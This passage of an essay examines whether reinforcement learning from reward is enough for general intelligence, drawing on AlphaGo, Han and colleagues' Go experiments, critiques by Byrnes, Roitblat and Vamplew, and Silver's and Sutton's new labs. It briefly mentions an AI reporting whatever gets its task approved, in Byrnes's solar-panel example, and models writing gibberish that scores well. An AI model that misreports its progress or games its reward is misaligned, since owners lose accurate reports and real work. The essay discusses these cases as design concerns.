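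Much of this argument depends on the word "maximise". A learner improves by steps it can find, and may stop far short of the maximum, like the agent that picks up the coin and never discovers the chest. Squirrels would rarely be hungry if they farmed hazelnuts, but they don't farm, even though they live in the same world as people. A pebble collector could spend its life walking up and down one beach. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's limited capacity restricts what it can learn, and they leave open how to build one that would learn more. So a rich world can make language useful, but that doesn't ensure that any particular learner will acquire it.

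"Reward is enough" argues that prediction couldn't be enough on its own. A network that predicts its surroundings perfectly still has no basis for choosing one action over another. Copying people would give it actions, but mostly ones that people already know. In the paper's example, a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

### Go without human games

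Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from games between skilled human players, then improved through RL by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began by playing at random and got a reward of 1 for each win and −1 for each loss. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

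Go researchers had worked on openings, local fights and endgames with separate techniques, and had trouble combining them. A DeepMind program rewarded only for winning learned all of these together. It also learned things that nobody had defined satisfactorily, such as how to balance influence over the board against secure territory, and it discovered new openings. This is what Silver and colleagues would predict, but the program learned only Go, and DeepMind had to train a separate copy for chess.

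The score of 100 to none doesn't show how much the human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also changed the network and the way it searched for moves. DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training a network of the new design to predict human moves. This network became better than the self-taught one at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games got no RL afterwards, so the comparison leaves open whether human examples are a bad start for an agent that later learns from reward.

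### Starting from scratch on a smaller board

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, tested this on a 9 by 9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players and then trained with RL, but with a penalty for moving away from the style they had learned:

objective = reward − β × divergence

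The divergence measures how much the agent's play has changed since it learned by imitation, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Suppose that in some position the agent chose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent after imitation, and that B is better. Reversing those percentages gives a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76, so the penalty is 0.18 if β is 0.1 and 0.88 if β is 0.5. The agent now plays B 80 percentage points more often. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the change is worthwhile only if B's chance of winning is at least 11 percentage points higher than A's when β is 0.1, and 55 points higher when β is 0.5.

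The agent trained from scratch won 66 per cent of its games against the agent with β = 0.1, and 92 per cent against the one with β = 0.5. It won every game against an agent trained only by imitation.

The penalty evidently caused much of the damage. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could play equally well. The human games may therefore have done little harm by themselves. But developers of language models often use a similar penalty, because a model that strays too far from its pretraining can start writing gibberish that scores well. Habits learned in pretraining could therefore limit those models.

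Han and colleagues argue that language models should follow AlphaZero and learn to reason from reward from the outset. To support this, they gave six models simple tasks in two deliberately odd programming languages, along with the rules and some examples. In one language, OpenAI's o1 copied a string of five characters correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the other five models scored between 0 and 9 per cent. None of the six could reliably sort a list of five items. OpenAI had trained o1 extensively with RL, which may explain its lead, but o1 also differed from the others in many ways. All six models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

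In a more controlled experiment, the researchers used Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained language model. It had to choose which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Two vectors are perpendicular if multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives zero. For example, [1, 2] and [4, −2] are perpendicular because 1 × 4 + 2 × (−2) = 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

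| Training after pretraining | Practised problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| RL | 94 | 93 |
| Supervised training, then RL | 100 | 80 |

Supervised training made the model worse at new problems. The training examples contained only questions and answers, so the model learned to answer without reasoning first. RL then had no reasoning to improve. Examples that included the reasoning might have produced a better result.

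This experiment compares two ways of continuing after pretraining. It doesn't test RL alone, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and got 89 per cent of the new problems right before any RL. Han and colleagues concede that RL from scratch isn't feasible for language at present. With a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, a model that wrote at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts.

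They propose starting with artificial puzzles that use only a few symbols. Once a model can reason about these, developers would keep the middle layers of its network and attach new input and output layers for language. They note that developers often train models on computer code before natural language, and take this as a hint that the approach could work. But they haven't built such a model, and they warn that puzzles that are too narrow could limit a model much as human text does.

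### Trivial, false or circular

Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the hypothesis could mean two things. If evolution counts as maximising reward, the hypothesis is trivially true, since evolution produced perception and language. If it means that each animal learns these abilities from reward during its own life, he thinks it is mostly false. Much of the brain learns from other signals, and he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus hardly learn at all. They calculate the reward, so if they learned to maximise it, they could just produce a high reward whatever the animal did.

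Silver and colleagues briefly distinguish evolution from learning. They suggest that selection for fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it develops into an adult's. They also say that an effective agent can use more than the reward, for instance by learning to predict what it will observe. Byrnes expected them to reply that a system with several kinds of learning is still RL, only more sophisticated. He doesn't dispute that, but says it isn't the impression he got from the paper.

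The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because an ability can serve reward without being learned from reward. Mice probably evolved a visual system that can learn to tell leaves from circles because such learning helped their ancestors find food. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, mice learned the difference even when neither pattern led to water. The hypothesis is about what abilities are for, so this result is no evidence against it. But anyone building an agent needs to know which signal should train each part, and the result suggests that reward isn't the right signal for all of them. Byrnes's view fits the weak conclusion, since he expects a future general intelligence to use RL to choose its actions and even its thoughts, with self-supervised learning alongside.

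Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to saying that a person who wants to be wealthy only has to accumulate a lot of money.

The complaint is only partly fair. It would be circular to say that an agent that gets a lot of reward must be good at getting it. But the claim that such an agent must have memory or language could be false, and is false in simple environments.

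Roitblat's other, stronger objection is that reward can make an existing action more frequent but can't create a new one. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however useful that would be, because it never does anything close enough for reward to strengthen. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because its designers gave it the rules of the game, the possible moves, a way to search through them and an equally strong opponent. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game or which moves were allowed.

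DeepMind later removed some of this help. MuZero learned for itself how to predict the results of its moves, and played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero. Selection can also produce something new by combining simple actions, since even a brilliant opening consists of ordinary legal moves. But the agent has to stumble on a useful combination before reward can strengthen it, as with the box that opens only after ten correct moves.

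One reader of Roitblat's article replied that brains probably developed from very simple reward-learning mechanisms that helped creatures survive, and that an AI could likewise develop its own ways of learning. That may be right, but it is the evolutionary version of the hypothesis, which Byrnes considers trivial.

### One number or several

Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents can maximise reward, but argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number is a poor way to represent it. They would give an agent several rewards and let it track each one.

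Suppose a kitchen robot gets scores out of 10 for cleanliness and for the safety of children nearby. It can clean fast and dangerously (10 and 0), do nothing (0 and 10) or clean carefully (4 and 4). The designers combine the scores into one reward:

reward = w × cleanliness + (1 − w) × safety

Careful cleaning earns 4 whatever the weight w. Dangerous cleaning earns 10w and doing nothing earns 10(1 − w), so at least one of these always earns 5 or more. No value of w will make the robot clean carefully, although most families would want it to.

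The designers could solve this by making the reward equal to the lower of the two scores, which gives 4 for careful cleaning and 0 for the other options. So a single number can represent this preference, as Silver and colleagues say it can for a wide range of goals. A single number works less well when preferences change. If the children grow up and leave, a robot that has learned to predict cleanliness and safety separately can switch to fast cleaning at once. A robot that has learned to predict only the lower score has to discover by trial and error which behaviour now gets the most reward.

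Animals seem to be more like the robot with separate predictions, since Mollenauer's rats slowed down as soon as they were no longer hungry.

Byrnes wants several rewards for a different reason. He imagines an AI that designs a better solar panel and reports its progress to its owner. If one reward for better panels shapes both activities, the AI may learn to say whatever gets the panel built. He would therefore train the part that chooses the AI's words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication.

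### What evolution gave the infant

Premise 4 is that infants have no hidden equivalent of reward training. The finches that practised alone are a reason to think infants may have internal rewards. Evolution is another possible equivalent. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals with more suitable brains, bodies and drives left more offspring, and Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward. If they are right, every newborn is the product of a vast search guided by reward, and comparing a newborn with an agent whose connections start out random is unfair.

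Anthony Zador made a similar case in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He concluded that animals owe much of their behaviour to their genes rather than to clever learning. But he also calculated how little the human genome can specify.

The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes uses a full byte for each letter.) The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing the neuron each connection leads to would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

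The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could easily list every connection. The human brain has too many connections for that, so the human genome has to encode general rules for wiring it. These rules can determine the rough layout, how connections change with experience and what the infant finds rewarding. The infant then has to learn most of the detail.

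This calculation limits how much evolution can have passed on, but the limit isn't trivially small. 750 megabytes would hold 375 million parameters at two bytes each, and Aw and colleagues' smaller network needed only 170 million to find objects in photographs. Most of the genome has nothing to do with wiring the brain, and genes don't work like a list of parameters. Still, the genome might have room for some useful knowledge about objects, as Spelke believes.

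In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps adults play a video game. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, then made versions that looked different but worked the same. In some versions, meaningless patterns replaced the recognisable pictures. People finished the original in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when enough of it was disguised. The most important knowledge was very general, such as the idea that a scene contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

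An RL agent that starts from scratch has none of this knowledge, so a comparison with adult players provides little evidence of which learns better. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge came from evolution. Nobody is born knowing what a ladder is for, and the players had spent decades learning about objects. A newborn would have a much smaller advantage over the agent.

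Premise 4, taken literally, is false if natural selection counts as reward training. That helps the reward-is-enough hypothesis only if a similar search is feasible. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated in 2020 that repeating all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history would take about 10⁴¹ operations. A data centre with roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, performing 10²⁰ operations a second, would need about 30 trillion years. Engineers could probably find a much faster method than evolution, but nobody knows how much faster.

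AdA, the agent that adapted to new tasks in a simulated world, is a smaller example of such a search, with RL over an enormous number of tasks in place of evolution. It supports the hypothesis more than AlphaZero does, because the training produced an agent that could learn new tasks rather than one that could only play a game.

Evolution gives less support to the claim that RL alone is enough. It gave infants brains that learn in several ways, including some that don't seem to need reward. An agent that starts from scratch with only an explicit reward would have to discover those for itself or do without them.

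### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver and Sutton now run separate companies trying to build agents that learn from their own experience. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn describes as Europe's largest ever seed round (the first big investment in a start-up). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, says Ineffable wants to build a "super learner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these announcements included a research result.

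The case for the company therefore rests on its founders' earlier work. Sovereign AI cites AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. But AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaProof from a network pretrained on code and mathematical text, so only AlphaZero learned without human examples. Three of the six cofounders who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II at the level of top human players but also began by imitating recorded human games. These systems are good evidence that RL can improve an agent beyond the human examples it starts from, but weaker evidence that an agent can learn without such examples in tasks less clearly defined than a board game.

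Sutton, who founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, also uses infants to make his case. NUS News describes him showing an audience a video of a baby crawling around a play area and examining toys, as an example of the learning from experience that language models lack. Critics of RL could use the same video to argue that the baby gets no rewards.

The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports Oak Lab's first research result, a method called NetworkIDBD. It improves on the standard way of adjusting a network's connections, which doesn't separate useful signals from noise. Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and the number on a bus ticket. The standard method uses every error to adjust the connections from both inputs. Sutton's earlier algorithm, IDBD, gives each connection its own step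 size, which grows when successive corrections point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out, so the connection from the bus ticket number soon almost stops changing. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD found the real pattern where noise overwhelmed the standard method.

Sutton and several colleagues had already reported in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary networks gradually lose their ability to learn when they train on a long series of tasks. Occasionally replacing a few little-used units with new random ones prevented this. Both results could be important for agents that never stop learning, but they would also help networks trained on prediction or labels, so they don't show that reward is enough.

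The larger plan is a design called OaK. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk by Sutton, every part of it learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new concepts in five steps. An infant with a rattle might go through them like this:

1. It forms a new feature, such as "there is a rattling noise".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur.
3. It learns a skill that achieves this, which is shaking the rattle.
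4. It learns a model of the skill, including what usually happens afterwards. Perhaps its father looks round.
5. It uses the model to plan, and shakes the rattle when it wants his attention.

An OaK agent would set most of its own tasks and learn its models by prediction, so the architecture goes well beyond RL alone. Someone who holds the weak conclusion could support it.

Nobody has built the complete design. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the two founders, Sutton said they have "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps. Oak Lab's stated goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admitted that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects hardware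 to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so an agent that ran on 2,000 watts today would need only 20 by then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use even less power than that, but they haven't demonstrated such an algorithm.

Sutton still doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. In a lecture in May 2026 he said "we just have to see" whether another approach replaces them, The Tech (2026) reported. But his objection to human data seems to have softened since his interview with Patel, when he called it a mistake to start from a model that imitates people. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning need not be opposed. Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that their main disagreement is with stopping the learning afterwards. He also wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience.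 That is much closer to Karpathy's view that pretraining is the way to make RL work. But Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch, so that it also learns how to keep learning, rather than add Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing one.
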